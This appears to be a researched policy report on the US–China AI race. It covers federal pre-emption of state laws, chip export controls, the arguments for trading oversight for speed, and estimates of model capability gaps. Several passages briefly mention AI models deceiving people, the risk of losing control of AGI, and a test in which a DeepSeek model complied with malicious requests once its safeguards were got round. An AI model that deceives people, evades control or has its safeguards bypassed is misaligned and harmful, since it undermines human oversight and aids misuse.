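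Their current bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate the businesses that use AI, protect minors and decide what their own agencies buy. On 19 November Trahan proposed going further with "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal one. Federal law would then be a minimum that states could add to, which would reverse the purpose of the 2025 moratorium. Judges or officials would also have the awkward job of deciding which of two quite different laws protects people more.

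As of December 2026, no federal statute generally pre-empts state AI laws. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) predicts that the midterm elections will leave the patchwork of state laws in place, though they could also lead to a federal standard. Trump can veto any bill that Congress passes.

### "Whoever wins AI wins"

American leaders were still using the race to answer calls for restraint in September 2026. On the 8th, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an event hosted by the news site Breitbart that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away in AI. He said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won, according to an International Business Times report reposted as *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026).

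Four days later Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Musk and Altman publicly agreed. Asked during a visit to Ireland whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, Trump said the United States was ahead of China and added, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by AsiaOne. He accepted that some regulation was needed but gave no details, and blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings. The next day, The Irish Times (2026) reported that Trump had called efforts to restrict AI part of a "sick conspiracy" and considered himself the only guardrail it needed.

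House Speaker Mike Johnson was more open to rules. He wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures", as long as the country did not "lose our edge in the global competition on this with China". A safety law could meet that condition as stated, but Johnson did not say how much delay would be too much, so he could support or oppose almost any bill on this basis.

Bessent's race rhetoric was a poor guide to what followed. About a week after the Breitbart event, he told Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, that the United States was open to discussing shared AI risks with China. By 21 September the two governments had proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that threaten national security, as Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. Wanting to win the race does not rule out wanting a way to report accidents.

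### Chips for China

Export controls are the best test of the race framing as a guide to policy, because they concern the rival directly and officials have both tightened and loosened them.

| Date | Decision | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Biden administration restricts sales of advanced AI chips | Tighter |
| November 2023 | Companies with Chinese headquarters or parents need licences even for their sites abroad | Tighter |
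| January 2025 | Biden's "diffusion rule" sets limits on chip exports worldwide | Tighter |
| April–May 2025 | The Trump administration requires licences for Nvidia's H20 chip, then says it will not enforce the diffusion rule | Mixed |
| July 2025 | The administration agrees to let H20 sales resume | Looser |
| January 2026 | Officials begin to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case | Looser |
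| November 2026 | New licence rules cover overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the first controls in a speech three weeks before they appeared. He said America had once aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The rules cited narrower dangers, including weapons development and surveillance.

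The Trump administration used the same race to justify selling chips to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology while keeping the best chips at home. Huang had been making a similar argument to Trump, adding that if Chinese companies built their software around Nvidia's chips, Chinese chipmakers would lose the customers they needed to improve.

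After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. The January 2026 rule attached conditions. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* lists a 25% tariff, customer checks, and a cap on volume at 50% of US sales. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* adds that an independent American laboratory had to confirm each chip's capabilities. Some of these conditions address military risk, but the tariff does not make a chip less of a threat to America's lead. Trade relations and revenue evidently mattered as well as the race.

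China's reaction cast doubt on the argument that sales would create dependence. American officials approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Yet in July a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. Beijing was holding the chips back with its own import licences, and it had good reason to limit them after hearing American officials talk about addiction. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that ByteDance and Tencent received some in August but had to keep most of their allowance outside mainland China.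 James also describes Chinese-made chips as already cornering the market.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in late October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why, Reuters reported in an article carried by Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

The day before that announcement, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. Its existing controls covered chips sold to Chinese-owned companies abroad, as the department had reminded exporters in May in guidance summarized by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But a Chinese company could still rent computing power from someone else's data centre in a country such as Malaysia. The new rule restricts chip exports to data centres that supply "significant volumes" of computing to companies based in China and other countries under American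 arms embargoes, according to CNN's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). It also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Lutnick saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the department skipped the usual public comment period. The rule's stated purpose was to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models, a return to Sullivan's reasoning.

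The rule probably came out when it did because of a scandal, although officials had one ready because they were worried about China. Huang had resigned the previous week after reports about his personal life, including a relationship with an employee of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that American officials were investigating over chips that may have gone to China. (Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, as NPR reported.) The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the rule "long-awaited" but also a sign of how the affair was influencing the administration. The House had voted 369 to 22 in January for a bill to close the same gap. The administration was still divided when the rule came out. Bessent had challenged Lutnick over the issue in the White House Situation Room earlier that month.

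Like Anthropic and Nvidia, these officials all wanted America to win but disagreed about what it should lead in. If computing power matters most, every H200 sold to China narrows the lead, but if worldwide use of American technology matters most, every sale that China doesn't make strengthens America's position. Choosing between these views requires evidence about how quickly Chinese chipmakers are improving, what Chinese companies would do with extra chips, and whether access to Nvidia's products would make them stop buying Chinese ones. The race framing makes the decision seem urgent but provides none of that evidence.

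American officials have not agreed on a measure of success, so the supporters of each reversal could present it as a step towards victory. Someone who favours the framing could fairly reply that generals often disagree about strategy and are still right to want to win, but generals can usually agree afterwards on whether they won.

### How much did the argument change?

The race argument has worked best where a president or an agency could act alone. Trump revoked Biden's order, published the Action Plan and signed the December order without a vote in Congress. Where legislators had to vote on the issue on its own, the argument usually failed. California's legislature passed SB 1047 and then SB 53, and the Senate removed the moratorium. About a week after Trump's order against state AI laws, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, which places duties on large developers similar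 to those in SB 53.

This pattern suggests the race argument mostly helps people do what they already want. Trump's officials wanted fewer rules for many industries, including some where China barely competes. Companies had also resisted AI rules without mentioning China. In May 2023, Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, which was an ordinary complaint about regulation. Congress had failed for years to pass a general privacy law, so the race argument isn't needed to explain its failure to pass an AI safety law. The Associated Press attributes the failure of even narrow proposals to a general reluctance to regulate technology companies.

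Fear of losing to China has not stopped local objections to data centres, whose effect on electricity bills is easier to notice than a national lead in AI. Trump has directed many of his warnings about losing to China at people who want to restrict data centres, but state legislators are introducing such restrictions at a record pace, and politicians in both parties are distancing themselves from the projects.

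The race argument may have had its greatest effect on federal pre-emption of state AI laws. Republicans have traditionally defended the right of states to make their own laws, and a national emergency gives them a reason to make an exception. Without the race argument, the case for the moratorium would have rested on companies' convenience, and House leaders probably would not have tried to ban state AI laws for a decade. Even so, too few Republicans have accepted the exception so far to pass a statute.

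Rivalry with China has shaped export controls more than it has shaped any domestic measure, since a government has little reason to deny chips to a country it doesn't see as a competitor. But a government worried only about Chinese weapons and surveillance might also have restricted the most advanced chips, even if it didn't see AI as a race that someone will win.

These cases leave out less visible effects. A legislator who expects opponents to say that a bill helps China may weaken it before publishing it or never write it. Wiener's second bill was much milder than his first, SB 1047, presumably in part because of the opposition to SB 1047, including the talk of China. Nobody has counted how many other bills changed in this way. The argument could therefore have influenced the content of laws more than its poor record in votes suggests.

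## What is the argument for putting speed first?

Advocates of speed make six main arguments, though few people rely on all of them. Some fear that a rival will gain lasting dominance. Others care more about who writes the rules for AI, having time to make it safe, ending a dangerous period of uncertainty, not being the only one to slow down, or getting treatments to waiting patients sooner.

They also disagree about regulation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants the United States to stay ahead while its developers follow binding safety rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Trump's January 2025 order, which aimed to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The White House described the safety requirements it had scrapped as a threat to American leadership.

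### A decisive advantage

According to the dominance doctrine, a lead in AI becomes a decisive strategic advantage once AI takes over AI research. Anthropic adds that a developer with more chips can run more experiments and find more ways to make models efficient, and those discoveries let it do more with the same chips.

Anthropic also expects new abilities to reach armed forces within weeks. Its main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and chain them together into an attack. Anthropic gave the model to selected partners in April 2026. With access to it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed almost twenty times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

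A weaker version of the argument does not assume that the leader will gain a decisive advantage. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a strategy paper from the consultancy American Global Strategies, warns that countries that fall behind will depend on foreign technology and be "vulnerable to coercion".

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon gives the best reply to the strong version. He argues that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI. To disarm a nuclear power, a country would have to carry out an enormously complex attack that it could never test in real conditions. The defender could add decoys, disconnect systems from networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. So even a country with a huge economic and military lead could not safely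 invade a nuclear-armed rival.

That still leaves room for cyberattacks and economic pressure, which nuclear weapons do little to prevent. Governments may also not believe Fearon's argument. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that a government could attack because it fears, even wrongly, that its rival is about to gain the ability to disarm it. Trying to gain a decisive advantage could therefore start a war before anyone gains that advantage.

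Advocates also rarely say which capability a country must lead in, by how much, or for how long. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* criticizes American strategy on similar grounds. People who put frontier research first assume that rivals will struggle to copy breakthroughs, while those who want to spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite.

Anthropic is more specific than most about the lead it wants, which is 12 to 24 months by 2028. It considers the capability of models more important than adoption at home, distribution abroad or political stability. But it doesn't say how long the lead must last, and it warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. Without a finish line, anyone who wants to postpone safety rules until America has won would be postponing them indefinitely.

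### Who sets the standards

Many advocates want democracies to lead because they expect the leader to shape how everyone uses AI. Anthropic's paper is most concrete about repression. Authoritarian rulers have needed many people to carry out surveillance and enforce their orders, which has limited the rulers' power. AI could remove that limit. Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data to control people in Xinjiang, and China has exported this kind of technology to other autocracies.

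In 2024, Amodei proposed an alliance of democracies, the "entente", meant to turn a technological lead into a political settlement. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until it was in their interest to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits". That passage appears in *The Hopium Wars*, a critical essay by the physicist Max Tegmark. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had the upper hand. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), which Eric Schmidt co-authored, likewise urged the United States to work with its allies to secure a "democratic advantage" in frontier AI.

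In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Gilad Abiri replies that building a system first does not mean keeping control of it. An authoritarian government could steal or download a model and remove its safeguards. A democracy that neglected security in its hurry would make this easier.

Being widely used may also matter more for setting standards than being first. NYU DRI's *The Sovereignty Trap and Other Lessons*, a summary of a discussion among officials, companies and academics, reports the view that democracies pay too much attention to whose model is most capable and too little to market share and supply chains. In Anthropic's own pessimistic scenario, Chinese models are slightly weaker than American ones but cheaper, and they spread through Huawei and Alibaba data centres until Beijing has significant influence over many markets. If that can happen while America has the best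 models, leading at the frontier is not enough to set standards.

A democratic government also does not guarantee democratic control of AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei ranked AI companies as "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, partly because the companies could influence many millions of users. A country that abandons its own safety rules has fewer to offer others as a standard.

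### Time to work on safety

A developer eighteen months ahead of its rivals can spend an extra month on testing without losing its lead, but one only a week ahead can't. Anthropic therefore argues that a large American lead would be good for safety, because in a close race companies would feel pressure to skip precautions and governments would hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic also considers Chinese developers less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any results from safety evaluations. American government testers found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when they used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

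Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about controlling powerful ones. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would be especially valuable and could greatly reduce the risk.

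On this view, a lead gives America time to work on safety without falling behind. If America is eighteen months ahead and spends six months on safety while China keeps going, it is still a year ahead. But Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that American models were "at least several months" ahead, which leaves little time for safety work unless China slows down too.

The larger problem is that someone has to decide to use the lead for safety work. Every extra month of that work narrows the lead, so officials who judge policies by who is ahead will always have a reason to delay it. Building the lead also uses up time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, acknowledges that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices but that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

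Some researchers also argue for speed because they can only learn how advanced models fail by working with them. Abiri replies that researchers already have full access to frontier models and still cannot reliably stop them from deceiving people, so they lack understanding rather than access. This seems too dismissive, since studying models is one way to gain understanding. Abiri argues more convincingly that regulation need not block the research. A law can require tests before release and still let researchers study an unreleased model.

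### Speed as a way out of uncertainty

In "Racing Toward Clarity," part of the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster transition to AGI would shorten the most dangerous period, even if nobody wins the race. She thinks this is the period before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got. Similar uncertainty about nuclear weapons contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. AI progress is even harder to observe because it is hidden in code and data, whereas satellites can count missiles.

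Kreps also expects AGI to help prevent wars. Before ordering a blockade, for example, a government could simulate how its adversary would interpret it. If rival governments used separate systems with shared methods, they might reach similar forecasts and misread each other less often. All this depends on governments being able to see published test results and how much computing power developers were using, though not the models' inner workings.

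In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that speed is itself dangerous because competitors cut corners. Kreps's two conditions also conflict with each other. A racing country wants to hide its progress, and Kreps concedes that disclosing more than a rival does could put a country at a disadvantage.

Kreps assumed that full AGI was still 15 to 30 years away, which made the dangerous period look very long. Amodei says that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about summer 2026. If he is right, the period may already be shrinking without any policy to speed up AI development, and governments have less time to agree on what to disclose. Kreps's argument is therefore more convincing as a case for openness than for speed.

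### If only one side slows down

Many people who would prefer a slower pace still oppose slowing down alone. RAND's *The Race to AGI* (2025) compares the situation of the United States and China to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off cooperating, but each does better for itself by refusing, whatever the other does. With AI, a country that races will win if its rival slows down and will avoid losing if its rival races too, so both race even though both would prefer a safer pace. A RAND model suggests that the incentives will favour acceleration until governments create ways to coordinate, based on shared knowledge of the risks.

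Amodei made this argument to the Senate in 2023, saying that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries with different values. In November 2026 he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". But he wants frontier developers in democratic countries to slow down together, so that none of them loses customers to a less careful competitor. Under his proposal, the United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls, which are meant to preserve its lead.

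The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the related difficulty that a careful developer pays for safety research, while its rivals can use the published results for free and spend their own money on making models more capable. The careful developer may fall behind as a result, but Amodei sees the copying as a benefit because safety methods that spread to rivals make their models safer.

The prisoner's dilemma exists only if racing is the best response to a rival that races. Tegmark calls the entente a "suicide race" because he expects people to build AGI before they know how to control it. If he is right, the winner loses control too, so slowing down is better even if the rival keeps going. In the version of the essay titled *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he presents this as a matter of American national security as well as ethics. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make a more moderate case in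 *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that supporters of racing underestimate its risks, overestimate what the winner would gain and neglect the alternatives.

Much of this disagreement is about how likely a careful developer is to lose control of its systems. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", whereas Tegmark does not expect the leader to have control at all. Someone who agrees with Amodei has a much stronger reason to fear being second.

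The argument for speed has little to do with ordinary safety rules. A law that makes developers publish test results will not give China the lead unless it substantially delays the developers. China has its own requirements too, including security assessments for public generative AI services, which began in 2023.

### Cures and growth

The case for speed that depends least on China is that people need what AI could provide. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI can bring forward a cure for a disease that kills 100,000 people a year, each year of avoidable delay means up to 100,000 preventable deaths. Most of those people will never know that a faster policy might have saved them, so a debate about safety can easily leave them out.

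However, delay usually postpones these benefits, while a catastrophe could destroy them for good. Amodei feels the urgency personally and still wants to slow down. Delaying frontier AI development by a year also need not delay treatments by a year, since researchers can keep using existing models and new drugs still have to go through clinical trials.

The argument does not support racing in particular, either. A cancer drug discovered in Shanghai would work equally well in Chicago. If the aim is to save lives, sharing discoveries may do more good than making sure one country makes them first.

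### Speed with rules, or instead of them

Advocates who share a goal can want different laws. In its 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan, Google complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" and often ignored the harm misguided regulation can do. Anthropic's *2028*, by contrast, hardly treats domestic safety rules as an obstacle. It recommends closing gaps in export controls, stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones, and promoting American AI abroad. The United States could do all of this and still regulate its developers strictly.

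The White House has moved some way towards accepting safety checks. In September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the administration was considering making it binding. Trump also backed building more data centres, so he was not giving up on speed (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026).

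Amodei wants Congress to go further. His proposed law would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside each company, and would limit how quickly developers could let AI improve itself. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If legislatures are this slow, a government that waits until it has won the AI race to write rules could be years too late.

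In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) treats resilience and risk management as core parts of a competitive strategy. A country that can recover from AI accidents and attacks may do better in a long contest than a faster but fragile one.

### What trading oversight for speed requires

Abiri's analysis is aimed at people who want speed instead of rules. They propose to "win first, tidy up later", and Abiri identifies three premises that this plan needs:

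- **Leads last.** A temporary burst of speed produces an advantage that rivals cannot quickly erase.
- **Rules slow developers substantially.** Removing them saves enough time to affect the race. (Abiri calls this the "low drag" assumption, which is confusing, because it means that rules create a lot of drag.)
- **The net effect on security is positive.** Getting there first adds more security than lightly regulated development takes away.

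Suppose a government scraps a testing requirement to help its developers get ahead. If the tests took only a few days, the government gains almost nothing. If they took six months but rivals catch up straight away, the gain disappears while the risks from untested models remain. If the lead lasts but the untested models help criminals attack hospitals and power grids, the country may be ahead but less safe. The case for scrapping the requirement therefore fails if any one of the three premises is false.

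The first premise needs a qualification, which Abiri partly concedes. A lead doesn't have to last for decades if a year is long enough for the leader to do something decisive with it, such as securing its critical infrastructure.

Abiri concludes that all three premises fail. To test the effect on security, he borrows three time periods from Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony. The immediate dangers are cyberattacks and convincing fakes. Within a few years AI might help people make biological weapons, and later there might be AGI that nobody can control. Abiri argues that in each period governments would need the sort of rules they would drop if they followed the race argument, such as labels that show where an image came from or safety tests before release. This is a good reason to keep those rules. But Abiri says much more about the dangers of weak regulation than about the danger of a hostile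 government being first, and the third premise depends on comparing the two.

The "Regulation Sacrifice" that Abiri attacks is also an extreme position. Many opponents of regulation would say only that some rules do more harm than good. To judge that claim, one would have to apply the three premises to each rule separately.

If rules hardly slow developers, none of the six arguments gives a reason to remove them. The other two premises affect the arguments differently:

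| Argument for trading oversight for speed | If leads do not last | If the net effect on security is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive advantage | Fails, unless a short lead is enough to act on | Fails |
| Standards and values | Survives if early standards stick | Weaker, because the country gives up security for influence |
| Time for safety | Fails, because there is little time to spend | Fails, because the added danger outweighs the value of the time |
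| Way out of uncertainty | Survives, because nobody has to win | Fails, because its whole aim is greater security |
| One-sided restraint | Weaker, because a country that falls behind can catch up | Fails, because restraint is safer even alone |
| Medicine and growth | Survives | Survives only if the benefits outweigh the added danger |

The argument from medicine and growth holds up best, and like Kreps's argument it does not require America to beat China. The others depend more on how long a lead lasts. If rivals can catch up within months, America could do the same if it fell behind, so losing the lead through a mistake would be less serious than race rhetoric implies.

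The second premise is true of only some rules. Publishing a safety plan takes a developer little time, so speed is a poor reason to oppose a rule requiring one. Amodei's proposed slowdown is meant to delay development, but he argues that the extra safety is worth the delay and that coordination and export controls can protect America's lead.

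## Is there one race, and how long does a lead last?

Most arguments for speed assume that America is ahead and that its lead will last, which is Abiri's first premise. American developers have the most capable models, but estimates of their lead published in 2026 range from almost nothing to about eight months, depending on the test.

### The gap between the best models

In 2025 people often cited Stanford University figures showing the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrinking from about 9% in January 2024 to about 2% in February 2025. Those figures are now out of date because both countries have since replaced the models they compared. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the newest edition of the same survey, concludes that the gap "has closed almost completely". Business Today (2026) reports from the survey that Anthropic's top model led by 2.7% in March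 2026, after the two countries had "traded the lead multiple times since early 2025".

The 2.7% figure is hard to interpret. The 2025 edition used scores from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. If the 2.7% comes from the same scale, on which the best models score around 1,500, it equals about 40 points. Voters would then prefer the American model about 56% of the time, under the formula Arena borrowed from chess ratings. But many voters ask questions that both models answer well, so the votes might not reveal a large gap on harder tasks.

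The research group Epoch AI instead combines the results of dozens of tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models released up to December 2025 trailed by seven months on average, with a low of four and a high of fourteen. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), reports that Claude Fable 5 scores 163 on the index and Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, scores 158.

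Epoch AI found that the best scores had risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in September 2024. At that rate, a five-point gain would take a little over four months. Progress may have sped up since. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of eight points and four months. That suggests a rate of about 24 points a year, at which a five-point gain would take two and a half months.

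The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a wider gap when it tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April, putting the model about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI used a method from educational testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The model's chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ converts any number into a probability and gives 50% when ability equals difficulty. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points of ability triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance.

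The size of the gap varied greatly from test to test:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contest problems (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 97% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

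V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on well-known public tests. It did much worse on PortBench and the abstract puzzles, which CAISI chose partly because their questions are not public. On DeepSeek's own selection of tests, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. Developers can choose tests that favor their models, and training data can contain material from public tests. The US government has an interest in finding an American lead, but CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results.

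Kimi K3 produced the same kind of disagreement. It beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" America's lead. But the commentator scaling01 noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 tests Moonshot itself published.

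A week after the release, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in browser software, it never ran code of its choosing on the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. The testers looked only at hacking, so we can't tell from their results how Kimi K3 compares in medicine or law. But hacking is one of the abilities that matter most to people who worry about a military lead.

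Newspapers have reported several record lows that are inconsistent with one another. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Yet the AI Index had given 2.7% for March. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported a new low of around 3%. Bloomberg's series is useful evidence of a trend, since its average over the preceding year was 10% to 15%, but subtracting one organisation's percentage from another's would be misleading.

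### First place for less than three weeks

Companies overtake each other even faster than countries do. When Kimi K3 came out in July, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. By mid-September it was ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). On 28 October Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first. By 17 November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second.

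These changes suggest that several American companies can reach roughly the same level at roughly the same time, and that none has a secret method the others can't match. The changes are a poor guide to which company would reach AGI first. The ranking partly reflects release dates, and it leaves out models that companies keep to themselves. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place when Google had opened it only to selected users. Customers may also prefer a slightly weaker model if it is cheaper, faster or more reliable.

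The AI Action Plan compares the contest to the space race, which had an obvious end when astronauts planted a flag on the Moon. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no such finish line. Armed forces will keep adding capabilities, and rivals will keep acquiring them later. They find the economic version of the race even less convincing, because AI products have few network effects, the advantages that a service such as a social network gains from having many users. A business that uses Claude today can switch to GPT or Kimi without asking its customers to move. Arbel and Tokson accept that a company might still find a lasting advantage in cost, speed or the ability to work unsupervised, but monthly changes at the top of the rankings make that look unlikely for now.

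### Chips, power, people and robots

America's lead is clearest in computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI outspent them by even more. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures leave out money from the Chinese state.

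*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three leading frontier developers with a changing group of dozens in China. Having so many developers gives China more chances to produce a strong model, but it also spreads scarce chips more thinly.

Chinese companies have partly made up for the shortage by renting American chips in other countries, and the November 2026 export rule makes that harder. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month. The rule could delay it until 2027, according to a source quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Both forecasts come from anonymous sources.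 Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models about three or four times its size, so Chinese developers may also be responding to the shortage by making their models more efficient.

The AI Index puts China ahead in energy infrastructure, and Arbel and Tokson expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to be the final limits on AI progress. Cheap, plentiful power makes it easier to run less efficient chips in large numbers, but those chips must still be manufactured.

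The evidence on talent is mixed. China produces 23.2% of the world's AI publications and, according to Caixin Global (2026), 41% of the top papers, while the United States produced 50 leading models to China's 30. The Next Web reports an 89% fall in the number of AI specialists moving to the United States. That is a bad sign for America's future, but it measures only arrivals, and the fall has mostly not caused researchers who came earlier to leave.

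Adoption is the hardest to compare. China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, but factory robots don't necessarily use frontier AI, and counting them misses AI in offices, hospitals and schools. Lower prices could help Chinese models spread. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than a similarly capable American model on five of seven tests, by as much as 53%. Which country seems to lead therefore depends on what someone thinks will decide the contest, with a large American lead in computing power and a Chinese lead in factories.

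### From o1 to R1

A lead in AI models is hard to keep because knowledge spreads. The best-known case began in September 2024, when OpenAI released early versions of o1, its first reasoning model. Researchers had long suspected that a model would solve harder problems if it used more computing power to work through them before answering, but they didn't know whether the gains would keep growing until they saw o1's results.

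OpenAI said little about its methods, but rivals still benefited because they now knew that the approach worked and could move their researchers and chips to it without fearing a dead end. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. R1 scored about 139 on the Epoch index, compared with 137 for o1-mini, one of the September models, and 143 for the full version of o1, which OpenAI released in December.

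Arbel and Tokson think OpenAI's o1 also changed the contest. America's earlier lead depended heavily on chips, data and money, which China could not easily match. Once OpenAI showed that better methods could bring large gains, Chinese researchers could look for better methods too. Knowledge then flowed from China to America. Meta reportedly set up engineering "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had built R1. DeepSeek had itself used Meta's Llama models for smaller versions of R1.

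The dates don't prove that R1 depended on o1. DeepSeek may have been working on reasoning already, since four months is a short time to start from nothing. Spillover shortened America's lead but didn't end it, and DeepSeek didn't stay level after catching up. SCSP estimates from Epoch's data that America's lead over China fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 when R1 came out, then grew to about 9 by November 2025.

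### Learning from another model's answers

Developers can also learn from a rival's model more directly through distillation, in which they ask a strong "teacher" model many questions and train a "student" model on its answers. In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 of o1's answers, translating them with another OpenAI model and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from Alibaba. The case appears in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. A developer with few chips can pay for a difficult answer once and train on it repeatedly.

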